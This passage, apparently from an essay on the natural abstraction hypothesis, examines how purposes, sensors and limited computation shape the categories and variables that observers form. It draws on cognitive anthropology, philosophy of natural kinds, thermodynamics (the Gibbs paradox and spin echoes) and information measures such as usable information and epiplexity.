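Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches. They explained that birches fall ill easily and that people plant them everywhere, so the disease would have more chances to spread. On similar questions about mammals, Michigan students chose the more varied pair 96% of the time and the Itzaj 35%. One Itzaj woman chose a disease of rats and mice over one of tapirs and squirrels because rats and mice live close together, while tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a biting bat to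 pass it on.

The Itzaj do understand sampling. If they can check only two cobs when buying several bags of corn, they prefer to take them from different bags. But they and the maintenance workers treat the question about disease as one about how infection travels, while students and taxonomists mostly treat it as one about which bodies are vulnerable. Both are sensible questions, and people who ask either one still agree on what a birch or a rat is. The occupations also agreed fairly well about which trees are good examples, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81 between their ratings. These numbers come from five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten maintenance workers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between 86% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance.

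### Foods filed twice

People who are not professionals also classify the same things in two ways. In the seven studies of *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) found that people classify foods both by type, such as vegetables and meats, and by occasion, such as snacks and breakfast foods. When people sorted foods into groups, they relied mainly on type, though occasion had some influence. Occasion categories were harder to call to mind than type categories, but easier than newly invented ad hoc categories.

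The two kinds of category support different predictions. People who know that something is a fruit can infer what it contains, for example that it is sweet, while people who know that it is a breakfast food can infer when it is eaten and what it is likely to cost. In the terms of Eisenstat's notebooks, type and occasion are two latents with tags for different questions, and a person who has to answer both kinds of question keeps both latents.

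Barsalou's "things to save from a fire" could also become an established category through repeated use. He thought that a first-time camper makes up the category "things to take on a camping trip", while an experienced camper already has it in memory. He and Brian Ross tested this by having people work with ad hoc categories repeatedly for a week. Before the practice, people could not estimate how many members of each category had appeared in a list they had just seen. Afterwards, they could estimate this as well as they could for common categories. Categories that people make up for a purpose can therefore become ones they keep in memory.

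Purposes can also change how a mind represents a category it already has. In another experiment by Ross, people learned to diagnose invented diseases and then to choose treatments, which depended on only some of the symptoms. They later diagnosed more accurately from the symptoms that had mattered for treatment, and believed those symptoms had occurred more often. This is the best evidence in the group that goals change a concept itself, because the purpose distorted people's beliefs about the facts. The distortion was modest, though, since everyone had learned the same diseases.

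### Cooks, biologists and the causes of kinds

Philosophers have argued about whether any of these arrangements is the real one. John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, thinks that none is. He calls his view promiscuous realism, "realism" because the similarities people use to group organisms are real, and "promiscuous" because there are many such similarities and none has a special status. A cook separates garlic from onions, which botanists put in one genus. Carpenters sell as "cedar" the fragrant, rot-resistant wood of several trees, including the eastern redcedar, which botanists class as a juniper. Neither the cook nor the carpenter is mistaken about plants. Garlic does taste different from onion, and a cook has no reason to ignore taste just because biologists are interested in descent.

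Richard Boyd tried to explain what makes some groupings better than others. He described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causes keep them together. Dogs share a body plan, a set of behaviours and a sense of smell because they inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. Because the causes act on the whole group, someone who finds an enzyme in one dog can expect to find it in others. "Things to save from a fire" is not a natural kind in this sense. No cause has made the dog and the stereo alike, so nobody can learn about the dog by studying the stereo's wiring.

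Dupré's and Boyd's views are closer than these examples suggest. Weed trees belong to many botanical families, but fast growth, weak wood and a habit of sprouting where nobody planted them tend to go together, probably because a tree that grows quickly puts less material into its wood. If that is right, the gardener's category is one of Boyd's clusters, and an ecologist who doesn't share the gardener's concerns would still have a reason to form a similar concept. Breakfast foods are also a cluster, but human customs hold them together, so an observer would have to study what people eat in the morning, not just the chemistry of food, to find it. Boyd also allowed that a kind is natural relative to the inferences that some field of inquiry needs to make.

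Dupré therefore has a good case that more than one classification is correct, but a weak case for treating them all as equals. When the landscapers had to guess at unknown properties, they went back to biological categories, which is evidence that relatedness supports predictions nobody has planned for. "Ornamental tree" mostly supports the predictions it was made for. A defender of natural abstractions can accept more than one classification, as long as there are only a few and each supports predictions beyond those it was made for.

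### Can shared parts explain the differences?

Barsalou's own account of how people make new categories gives the defender a stronger reply. A person can take a stored concept and add or remove a property, as a dieter does when ordering a salad without dressing. Or the person can start from properties, such as "flammable" and "near a heat source" when trying to prevent fires. Barsalou suggested that people find members by going through familiar categories and testing each item. Someone looking for a restaurant with a view of the sunset goes through the local restaurants they know and checks which have large windows facing west. If this is how it works, people with different purposes build different categories, and only the concepts and properties they build them from need to be the same.

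The reply would be empty if the parts could form any category. Suppose a mind has 1,000 properties and makes each category by requiring two of them. It can then make 499,500 categories. A hundred objects can be divided into members and non-members in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30, so these pairs can produce fewer than one in a trillion trillion of the possible categories. That restricts the mind's categories, but Watanabe's theorem still applies to the choice of the 1,000 properties. The reply therefore needs evidence that different people start from similar parts. There is some evidence for this. Atran, Medin and Ross, in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, report that all societies seem to classify plants and animals in similar ways, and the Chicago experts shared a mainly biological classification beneath their professional ones.

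There is less evidence about artificial minds. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared dozens of language models with people's judgements about ordinary categories such as furniture and birds. The models' internal groupings matched the human categories well, but poorly matched people's judgements of which members were most typical. Similarly, the tree experts shared a category but differed over its best members. Language models learn from human writing, however, so their agreement with people about furniture is weak evidence that they would form the same categories independently. Ad hoc categories would be a harder test, because a model has to put together a category that text rarely mentions.

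Some of the parts also contain a goal of their own. "Things not to eat on a diet" breaks down into "edible" and "high in calories", and anyone with a laboratory can check both. "Things to save from a fire" breaks down roughly into "portable", "in danger" and "hard to replace", but what is hard to replace depends on the owner. A stranger who understands the category perfectly could still save the wrong box of photographs, because using the category requires knowledge of that particular person.

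## How sensors and instruments decide which variables appear

Harwood's two players saw the same board, and the Chicago tree experts sorted the same cards, but observers can also differ in what they can measure. A box of gas is a good test case because physicists understand gases well and Wentworth uses one as his main example of an abstraction that doesn't depend on the observer.

### What survives the collisions

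The microstate of a gas is the exact position and velocity of every molecule. In *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on his research, Wentworth argues that no real observer can use it for long. Each collision between molecules magnifies any error in the observer's knowledge of their velocities by some factor, so errors grow exponentially. Soon only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged still help with prediction: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with these same three numbers. Wentworth calls this the "territory-first" approach because it starts from the gas and hardly mentions minds.

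The errors grow extremely fast. In ordinary air, a molecule collides about seven billion times a second, and each collision magnifies an error in its path at least a hundredfold. An observer who began with errors of one part in 10^30 would lose track of the molecules after about fifteen collisions, or two nanoseconds. (The argument needs collisions, so it applies to real, thin gases. The molecules of a perfectly ideal gas never collide, and each would keep its own speed forever.)

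Estimates from Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate*, support the argument. They consider a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, whose energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of those bits help predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10^20 bits. The share of the bits that help predict the same quantity later is:

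| | One nanosecond later | One millisecond later |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | nearly 100% | 87% |
| Microstate | 50% | nearly 0% |

However, the collisions destroy no information, so someone who knew the microstate perfectly could in principle compute every later one. The argument therefore relies on the fact that no observer can measure with perfect precision. Wentworth thinks this limit applies even to a superintelligence, and for a gas that seems right.

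### An observer who cares about one molecule

In February 2024, Martín Soto, who also works on AI safety, suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale behaviour, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature contain nearly everything that an earlier measurement of the gas can tell us about its later state. That state includes the molecule's position, so he argued that the three numbers are a sufficient statistic for it too. He made an exception for someone who wants to know only a very fine detail of the position, because no measurement would beat a blind guess and an empty summary would do just as well.

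Soto replied in terms of macrostates, which are classes of microstates that an observer treats as the same. Grouping the microstates of the gas by pressure is unrelated to grouping them by the position of a chosen molecule, so learning the pressure doesn't help anyone find the molecule.

Both are right, because a sufficient statistic can contain useless information. Once the gas has mixed, the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so an observer needs only the shape of the box to predict its position. Knowing the pressure and temperature doesn't help. Wentworth showed that the usual summary includes everything this observer could use, but not that the observer would form that summary.

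Wentworth then argued that observers' instruments determine which microstates they can tell apart. Observers choose only how much of that information to throw away, so they cannot pick which macrostates to track. For example, someone who wants to follow one molecule cannot do so, because nobody can measure molecules precisely enough to overcome the chaos in their motion.

Suppose a natural abstraction is a summary that keeps almost all the useful information in the distinctions an observer's senses can make. Soto concluded that observers with different senses may then have different natural abstractions, because their senses make different distinctions. When Soto asked whether Wentworth disagreed, Wentworth said that it all sounded right.

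This concession matters, but the physics of the gas limits it. Poor senses can remove a variable from an observer's list, but no senses a physical creature could have would add a molecule's position in the distant future. Soto also pointed out that evolved animals should mostly want things they can detect, because a desire for anything else would never affect what they do.

### Two conditions for a good macrostate

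Shalizi and Moore had already worked out how to combine the observer's contribution with that of the physics. They imagine someone who takes imprecise readings of a system at regular intervals. Now compare two records of past readings, a and b. If they give the same probabilities for everything the observer will read in future, put them in the same class:

a ~ b if P(future readings | a) = P(future readings | b).

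Shalizi and Moore group observed histories that give the same probabilities for future observations into classes called causal states. Knowing the class allows predictions as good as those from the full record, and any other classification that predicts equally well only divides these classes more finely. The present class also gives the probabilities for the next one, and the earlier history adds nothing. Shalizi and Moore propose that a good macrostate must fit what the observer can measure, which depends on the observer, and evolve by its own rule, which depends on the system.

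Applying this test to a set of readings can show that they are already sufficient, as with the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas near equilibrium. The readings can also contain too little. One position of a steadily drifting particle is not enough to predict the next, but two positions give the velocity, and position and velocity together are enough. Similarly, predicting how iron responds to a magnetic field requires knowing which fields were applied to it in the past, unless the observer also measures its present magnetisation. Readings can also contain too much. If someone reads the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, at a fixed temperature, no reading helps predict the next, so all the classes merge into one.

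When the readings contain too little information, the observer learns that a variable is missing before having an instrument to measure it. Often, more than one variable can fill the gap. An observer who knows the pressure and volume of an ideal gas can add either the temperature or the number of molecules and get the same macrostates, because PV = NkT determines the other. So two observers with different instruments can arrive at the same summary.

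Shalizi and Moore say that a different set of initial readings will generally lead to different macrostates. An observer with one gauge for a whole box of fluid gets thermodynamics, which needs only a few numbers. An observer with gauges throughout the box gets hydrodynamics, which tracks density and flow from place to place. Both theories work well, and Shalizi and Moore think they coexist because they answer different questions.

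Shalizi and Moore's theory leaves open why the same few variables keep turning up. They ask why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems whose parts have nothing in common, and say that, as far as they know, nobody has an answer. The natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to explain much the same puzzle, and Wentworth's argument gives part of an answer. Energy stays constant in any isolated system, and temperature determines which way it flows when two bodies touch, so any observer who wants to predict that flow will find temperature useful.

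### Two kinds of argon

The instruments an observer has can also change how much work they can get out of a gas. Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with half a mole of one gas on the left and half a mole of another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, the gases mix, and standard thermodynamics gives an increase in entropy of

ΔS = nR ln 2 = 1 × 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 5.76 joules per kelvin.

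The entropy increase is zero if both halves contain the same gas, but any two different gases, however similar, give the full 5.76. Physicists call this sudden jump the Gibbs paradox, after Josiah Willard Gibbs.

*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) argues that there is no paradox and that Gibbs understood this by the 1870s. Entropy is a property of a macrostate, equal to k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the number of microstates that share the values the experimenter has chosen to measure. Two experimenters who measure different variables will put the same microstate into different macrostates, and they can assign different entropies without either being wrong.

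Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, that differ only in that A2 can pass through a rare metal, whifnium, and A1 cannot. Until someone discovers whifnium, chemists who say that mixing argon with argon leaves the entropy unchanged will correctly predict every measurement they can make.

After the discovery, an experimenter can fill the left half of the box with A1 and the right half with A2, and put a whifnium piston where the partition was. A2 passes through the piston, while A1 pushes against it and expands to fill the box. At 300 kelvin, this yields about 864 joules of work. A piston made of a second metal, which blocks only A2, yields another 864. The total, TΔS, is about 1,729 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight 176 metres. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat.

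A chemist who has never heard of whifnium would think this violates the second law of thermodynamics, because heat has turned entirely into work while the argon has the same pressure, temperature and energy as before. The experimenter with the pistons sees no violation, because the entropy of the argon rose by exactly as much as that of the surroundings fell. But this experimenter could be fooled in the same way by someone who knew how to separate A2 into two further kinds. Jaynes says that something like this very nearly happened with the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses. McGlynn (2025) finds it surprising that physicists have largely forgotten his treatment, and revives it for teaching.

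A defender of natural abstractions can fairly reply that the difference between A1 and A2 was there all along and that the better-equipped observer simply found it. Collisions also leave the amount of each kind unchanged, so it belongs on Wentworth's list. But Jaynes stipulates that the two argons move in exactly the same way, so knowing which is which doesn't help predict how the gas will move. The distinction matters only to someone who has whifnium or might come across some. Wentworth's three numbers are therefore enough to predict the motion of the gas, but not how much work someone can get out of it.

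### Order that only some experimenters can recover

A system can look completely disordered to one experimenter while another can restore its order. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like tiny spinning magnets, called spins. In a magnetic field, a radio pulse can tip the spins so that they turn in step and produce a signal. No magnet's field is perfectly even, so some spins turn slightly faster than others. They fall out of step, and the signal fades. An experimenter who measures only the signal would conclude that the order is gone.

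A second pulse brings it back. Consider a spin that turns faster than average by an amount δ. After a time τ, it is ahead by the angle δτ. The second pulse flips it so that it is behind by the same angle, and over the next interval τ it gains δτ again:

−δτ + δτ = 0.

The result is zero for every δ, so the fast and slow spins all line up at the same moment and the signal returns as a spin echo. A contributor to Physics Today's *More on the demons of thermodynamics* argues that the spins never became disordered, because each spin's angle still matched the field strength at its location.

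In Shalizi and Moore's terms, the signal alone makes a poor macrostate, because a sample about to produce an echo and a sample that has really settled down both give no signal but have different futures. Echoes therefore test coarse-graining, the grouping of microstates into macrostates. Lavis (2003) notes in *The spin-echo system reconsidered* that physicists have drawn conclusions about coarse-graining from this system partly because they can build it in a laboratory. Some conclude that coarse-grained descriptions cannot explain the echo, since these leave out the link between a spin's angle and its place in the field. Others define the macrostate by the spins and the positions of the molecules together, and find that the entropy never falls during an echo.

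In principle, an experimenter could unmix a gas the same way, by reversing every molecule's velocity. But the fifteen collisions that spoil a prediction would also spoil the reversal, unless every velocity were set to within about one part in 10^30. Spins in an uneven field drift apart at a steady rate, so a small error in the pulse stays small. Wentworth's argument holds for the gas because collisions multiply errors, but it doesn't hold for every system that looks disordered. Order can sometimes be recovered even when spins interact. Won-Kyu Rhim, Alexander Pines and John Waugh ran the evolution of coupled spins in a solid backwards for a limited time.

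### Does coarse-graining change the energy?

In February 2026, Margot Stakenborg, who trained in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, argued that even the example of a gas doesn't support Wentworth's view. Defining entropy requires counting microstates, but positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many. Physicists therefore divide the possible states into small cells and count those. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells, so the entropy is not uniquely defined, and Stakenborg concludes that the large-scale variables depend on a choice that another observer could make differently. The exact entropy, computed without cells, never changes under the laws of motion. Only the coarse-grained entropy, computed with cells, rises, so on this view the rise results from the chosen description.

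The size of the cells matters very little. If we double the volume of the cells for each molecule, each molecule has half as many cells available, so W falls by a factor of 2^N and the entropy falls by Nk ln 2. For one mole, this is 5.76 joules per kelvin, the same figure as for mixing, because both changes amount to one bit per molecule. The entropy falls by this amount whether the gas is hot or cold, compressed or expanded. Temperature and pressure depend only on how entropy changes with energy and volume, so they stay the same.

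The two argons show that Stakenborg is right that entropy depends on which quantities an observer chooses to measure, but energy doesn't depend on the observer. The total energy of a thin gas is the sum of ½mv² over its molecules, which doesn't involve cells or macrostates. Two observers who group the microstates differently will still agree on the energy and the number of molecules. Wentworth's list depends on collisions leaving these quantities unchanged, so Stakenborg's argument about coarse-graining does not affect it.

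Stakenborg also objects that temperature has no single microscopic basis. A gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature, but the average kinetic energy of molecules cannot define it for light. This seems to me to support Wentworth, because his hypothesis predicts summaries that work for such different systems.

An observer still has to choose a time span and a boundary for the system. Energy stays constant only if the box is insulated, and the number of molecules stays constant only if nothing reacts. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit mixed in a box for years until a spark turns every three molecules into two, but the spark doesn't change the number of atoms of each element. Observers can therefore track molecules if they expect no spark, but otherwise they have to count atoms.

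### Seeing blue with a black-and-white camera

Gas gauges all respond to the same few quantities, but cameras can differ more in what they detect. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood imagines two systems with the same goals and freedom to explore, identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If the first forms a concept of blue and the second doesn't, Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to blame the camera. He suspects that for any abstraction, someone could choose sensors that would keep a system from forming it. The hypothesis would then apply only to minds with similar senses, which would make it much less interesting.

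Wentworth replied that minds do not need similar sensors. The more their sensors differ, the more capable they have to be before their abstractions converge. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all four became useful abstractions as human abilities grew. (He has a separate argument, from general intelligence, for why capable agents would go to the trouble.)

The history of infrared supports him. In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and put thermometers in the different colours. A thermometer just beyond the red end, where he saw no light, warmed up more than the others. The thermometer already responded to infrared, but Herschel couldn't make sense of its readings until he added a new variable. Similarly, a black-and-white camera can detect colour if its owner photographs a scene through red, green and blue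 filters and compares the three pictures. James Clerk Maxwell used this method to produce a colour photograph in 1861.

An observer can discover a hidden variable only if it affects something the observer can already measure. Before whifnium was discovered, no thermometer or pressure gauge would have given a reason to suspect that there were two kinds of argon. Most variables that matter in everyday life have many measurable effects, so observers with different senses should usually be able to find them, though one observer may take centuries longer than another.

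An observer can recover a variable such as wavelength without recovering a human concept such as yellow. The yellow light of a sodium street lamp has a wavelength of about 589 nanometres. A screen can show the same yellow by mixing red and green light, with almost nothing at that wavelength. The two look alike to people because human eyes have only three kinds of colour receptor, and both lights stimulate them in the same proportions. Any observer with a prism and a detector would find that the two lights are quite different, and an alien with those instruments would have no reason to group them together unless it wanted to know how people see.

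## Measuring information for an observer with limited computation

Observers with identical instruments can still differ in what they can work out from the readings. Encryption is the extreme case. Suppose a spy intercepts a general's orders in a basic form of RSA, a scheme in which anyone can scramble a text but only the holder of a secret key can easily unscramble it. Each scrambled message corresponds to exactly one plain text. An ideal reasoner could scramble every possible text until one matched, so the mutual information between the message and the orders is as large as it can be. But the spy's ordinary computers can't finish that search, so the spy learns almost nothing.

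*Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, treats the neglect of computational limits as a gap in his theory. Its example is a one-way permutation, a reversible function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The mutual information between X and f(X) equals H(X), the full entropy of X. If one mind stores X and another stores f(X), they have the same concept by the standards of information theory, yet the second mind's version is useless to the first. The reviewers think "the same abstraction" should mean that translating between the two is fairly easy. Wentworth agreed that his results left this out.

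### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reasoner with a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor f looks at the data x, or at nothing, and gives a probability to every possible value of the target Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write Hᵥ(Y | X) for the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach with the data, and Hᵥ(Y) for the lowest without them. The usable information is the drop:

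Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

The observer must be able to ignore the data, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

A larger family never has a higher loss, but it can have less usable information, because usable information measures the reduction in loss and a smaller family may start with a higher loss. For example, an observer whose only possible predictions are 99% heads and 99% tails has an average loss of 3.33 bits on an unseen fair coin. Seeing the coin cuts that loss to 0.01 bits, so the observer gains 3.3 usable bits from a one-bit variable. An observer who could also predict 50% heads would gain only about one bit.

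The exclusive-or of two random bits shows the difference from mutual information most clearly. Let A and B be fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Together, the flips determine Y, so they contain one bit about it. Now restrict the observer to linear predictors, which compute a score

z = w₁A + w₂B + c

and turn it into a probability that Y is 1. A score of zero means fifty-fifty, and a high score means "almost certainly". The predictor needs high scores when the flips differ and low ones when they match. But the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the average score is the same in both cases. Because the loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident success, the best the observer can do is give a score of zero every time. Its loss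 is one bit with the flips and one bit without them.

| Data supplied | Mutual information with Y | Usable by a linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and the product AB | 1 | 1 |
| The exclusive-or, already computed | 1 | 1 |

The product helps because the exclusive-or equals A + B − 2AB, which is linear once someone has done the multiplication.

Mutual information can't increase in this way, because by the data processing inequality no function of X can contain more information about Y than X does. This limit doesn't apply to usable information, which Xu and colleagues say computation can create, as when someone decrypts the general's orders. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because the processing adds no new information about Y and only makes the existing information easier to use. An observer who can already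 multiply gets the full bit directly from A and B.

A summary is at best as useful to an ideal reasoner as the data behind it, but the one-bit exclusive-or is more useful to the linear observer than the two bits it was computed from. A concept can therefore be valuable because it stores the result of a calculation, and which calculations are worth storing depends on what the observer finds hard to compute.

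Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Multiplying two very large primes is easy and recovering them from the product is extremely hard, so for any feasible family the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product provides about the primes.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Xu and colleagues' definition of V can limit how long a predictor takes to run, but not how long it takes to find one. For any RSA key, there is a short, fast program with the secret key written into it that decrypts every message encrypted with that key. If V contains all fast programs, it contains this one, so the intercepted orders count as fully usable even though nobody could find the program. Xu and colleagues get the intuitive answer by choosing a family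 of language-processing functions that leaves decryption out.

### Streams that only look random

Cryptographers call two sources computationally indistinguishable if no test that runs in a feasible time can tell their outputs apart noticeably better than by guessing. A feasible time is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the key or seed. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream that is indistinguishable from coin flips in this sense. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a stream has this property exactly when no feasible predictor can guess its next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by chance. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do, and cryptographers generally assume that one-way functions exist.

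Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the stream has a million. The entropy of the stream is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the stream. An observer with limited computation still needs about a million bits to record it, and has no reason to categorize the generator differently from a real coin.

### How complex a source looks

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how complex a model it needs. James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a measure of the model's complexity in the theory called computational mechanics. They define the statistical complexity of a source as the entropy of its causal states, the classes of past readings that Shalizi and Moore used to build macrostates. This is how many bits about the past an ideal predictor has to remember. A fair coin has one causal state, since its history doesn't help predict the next toss, and so its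 complexity is zero. An endless run of 1s also has a complexity of zero. A source that alternates 0101… has two causal states, one for each possible next symbol, and a complexity of one bit.

A very simple source can need an endless list of states. Consider a machine that is either resting or ready. When resting, it prints 1 and then becomes ready half the time. When ready, it prints 0 and goes back to rest half the time, and otherwise prints 1 and stays ready. Someone who sees only the printout knows that the machine is resting after every 0, but each 1 makes it likelier that the machine is ready. After n consecutive 1s, the chance that the next symbol is 0 is n / (2(n + 1)):

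| 1s since the last 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next symbol is 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |

The chance is different for every count, so each count is a separate causal state. The machine stores one bit, but its ideal predictor has to store the count, which has no upper limit and takes about 2.7 bits on average.

*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes another small machine, mess3, with uncountably many causal states. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) notes that statistical complexity can be infinite in such cases. According to *Finitary Process Evolution I* (2018), having infinitely many causal states is the generic case. So predicting a source perfectly can require infinitely many states even when a small machine can generate it.

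How much memory an observer needs for prediction also depends on whether the memory is classical or quantum. In a row of tiny magnets, each tends to line up with its neighbour, and heat weakens this tendency. Even in a very hot row, where the last magnet barely affects the next, a classical model must store the last magnet's direction to predict as accurately as possible. *The classical-quantum divergence of complexity in modelling spin chains* (2015) found that, when complexity is measured by the memory a model needs, such rows are the most complex for classical models but very simple for quantum models, which can store two nearly equivalent histories in nearly identical states. *The Ambiguity of Simplicity* (2016) shows that which of two rows is simpler can also depend on whether the model is classical or quantum. Much of this difference comes from requiring the best possible prediction.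 A classical observer who tolerated a small error could forget the last magnet in a very hot row.

Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, describes statistical complexity as an objective property of the system. This is right in the sense that everyone who wants perfect predictions from a classical memory will compute the same number. But that standard assumes unlimited computation. If a pseudorandom generator runs on a 256-bit internal state, an observer with unlimited computation can work out the state from the output, and the statistical complexity is about 256 bits. An observer with limited computation can't distinguish the output from fair coin flips, and so would model it with one state and a complexity of zero.

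### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", builds the limit on computation into the measure of structure. Allow only programs P that finish within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂ (1 / P(X)).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random at that level of computing power. Finzi and colleagues proved that a pseudorandom stream has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, which matches how it looks to anyone without the seed. They also proved that, assuming one-way functions exist, epiplexity can grow without limit,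 though their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the length of the data.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. The easier method roughly estimates epiplexity as the area between a network's training loss curve and the curve's final level. The area is small if the loss never falls, because the network has found nothing to learn, or if it falls at once, because there was little to learn. The area is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, which indicates a lot of structure. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to reconstruct the trained network. It usually gives an estimate several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

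One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Any such rule is a table with eight entries. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

| Rule | Behaviour | Looks random | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Little | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Nearly everything | Low |
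| 54 | Patterns that move and collide | Part of it | High |

An ideal reasoner would find all three equally easy, because eight entries and the starting row determine the outcome. They differ in difficulty only for an observer without enough computation to carry out all the steps.

Finzi and colleagues also found that the order of the data matters. They trained networks on chess games, with the final position printed either before or after the moves. Guessing the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. The networks trained with the position first had higher epiplexity, whereas mutual information doesn't depend on order. They then trained both kinds of network to judge which side was ahead, and the position-first networks did significantly better, though the two kinds were about equal on chess puzzles. This is decent evidence that epiplexity tracks something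 networks can reuse on other tasks, but the experiment compares only two arrangements of one game.

Web text contained more epiplexity than chess, and chess more than small photographs, in which over 99% of the information was unpredictable pixel detail. This ranking is relative to the kind of network and the format of the data. In a separate estimate for larger compute budgets, recoding images into coarser units raised their epiplexity considerably.

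Two observers can also have the same epiplexity but quite different concepts, because two programs of the same length may have no parts in common.

### Can natural latents be restated?

Wentworth and Lorell define mediation and redundancy for ideal reasoners, using exact probabilities and entropies. In their theorem, two such reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses to explain how the parts are related. The theorem doesn't limit how hard that function is to compute. If Alice's latent for the turning gear is its speed, and Bob's is the speed put through a one-way permutation, both satisfy the conditions exactly, but Alice can't feasibly compute the speed from Bob's latent.

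*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the two conditions in terms of program length instead of probability, for reasoners who always find the shortest description of their data. A short program can then compute any natural latent from any other. This doesn't help with the encrypted speed, because a program that tries every possible input until one fits is a few lines long but could run for longer than the universe has existed.

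Redundancy and mediation could be defined more practically in terms of usable information. Redundancy would require that a feasible predictor can recover the latent from either patch of the gear. Mediation would require that, once the observer has the latent, one patch adds no usable information about the other. The encrypted speed fails this kind of mediation, because an observer who has only that number can't predict anything about one patch, so seeing the other would help a great deal. This seems right, since an observer with limited computation would have no reason to think in encrypted speeds.

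The proof that natural latents are unique uses rules of mutual information that don't hold for usable information, but indistinguishability can replace them. Here, Bob's latent mediates if he can use it to generate a fake second patch that no feasible test can tell from the real one, even when given the first patch. Suppose Alice can feasibly read her own latent from either real patch, and the two readings nearly always match. Comparing two readings is itself a feasible test, so her reading of the fake patch must match her reading of the first patch almost as often, or the comparison would expose the fake. Alice can therefore get her latent from Bob's by having him generate one fake patch and reading it. If both latents meet both conditions, the translation works in either direction.

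The argument needs Alice's readings to be among the tests that Bob's fakes can pass, which fails if she has far more computing power than he does. For example, a manufacturer might stamp two patches of the gear with successive stretches of one pseudorandom stream. The patches look to Bob like unrelated lists of random bits, so he needs no concept to connect them. Alice can find the seed, which is a natural latent for her, but nobody could reconstruct it from Bob's model.

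Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Here Alice predicts the second stretch from the first, while Bob gives fifty-fifty odds throughout. The theorem allows for some error in mediation and redundancy, but not in this assumption. For minds with very different computing power, it is therefore most relevant to the parts of the world that both predict about equally well.

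### Whether stronger observers come to agree

More computing power brings observers' predictions closer together. A larger family of predictors never has a higher loss, so every observer's loss falls towards the same minimum, the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reasoner. Only one set of probabilities reaches that minimum.

The models behind the predictions can change abruptly as computing power grows. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to predict rule 54 several steps ahead. At first, epiplexity rose with computing power, probably because the networks were learning to recognise more of the moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Past a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate rows became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped sharply. This network had probably learned to apply the eight-entry rule repeatedly,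 so it could do without the concepts for moving patterns that weaker observers needed.

Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon with natural data, because no physical observer has enough computing power to simulate a forest or a conversation from the laws of physics. More computing power should then reveal more structure. That is plausible, but different observers might still find different structure. In the chess experiment, the two orderings gave nearly the same results at small budgets, where the networks had probably learned only surface statistics, and the results differed more as the budget grew.

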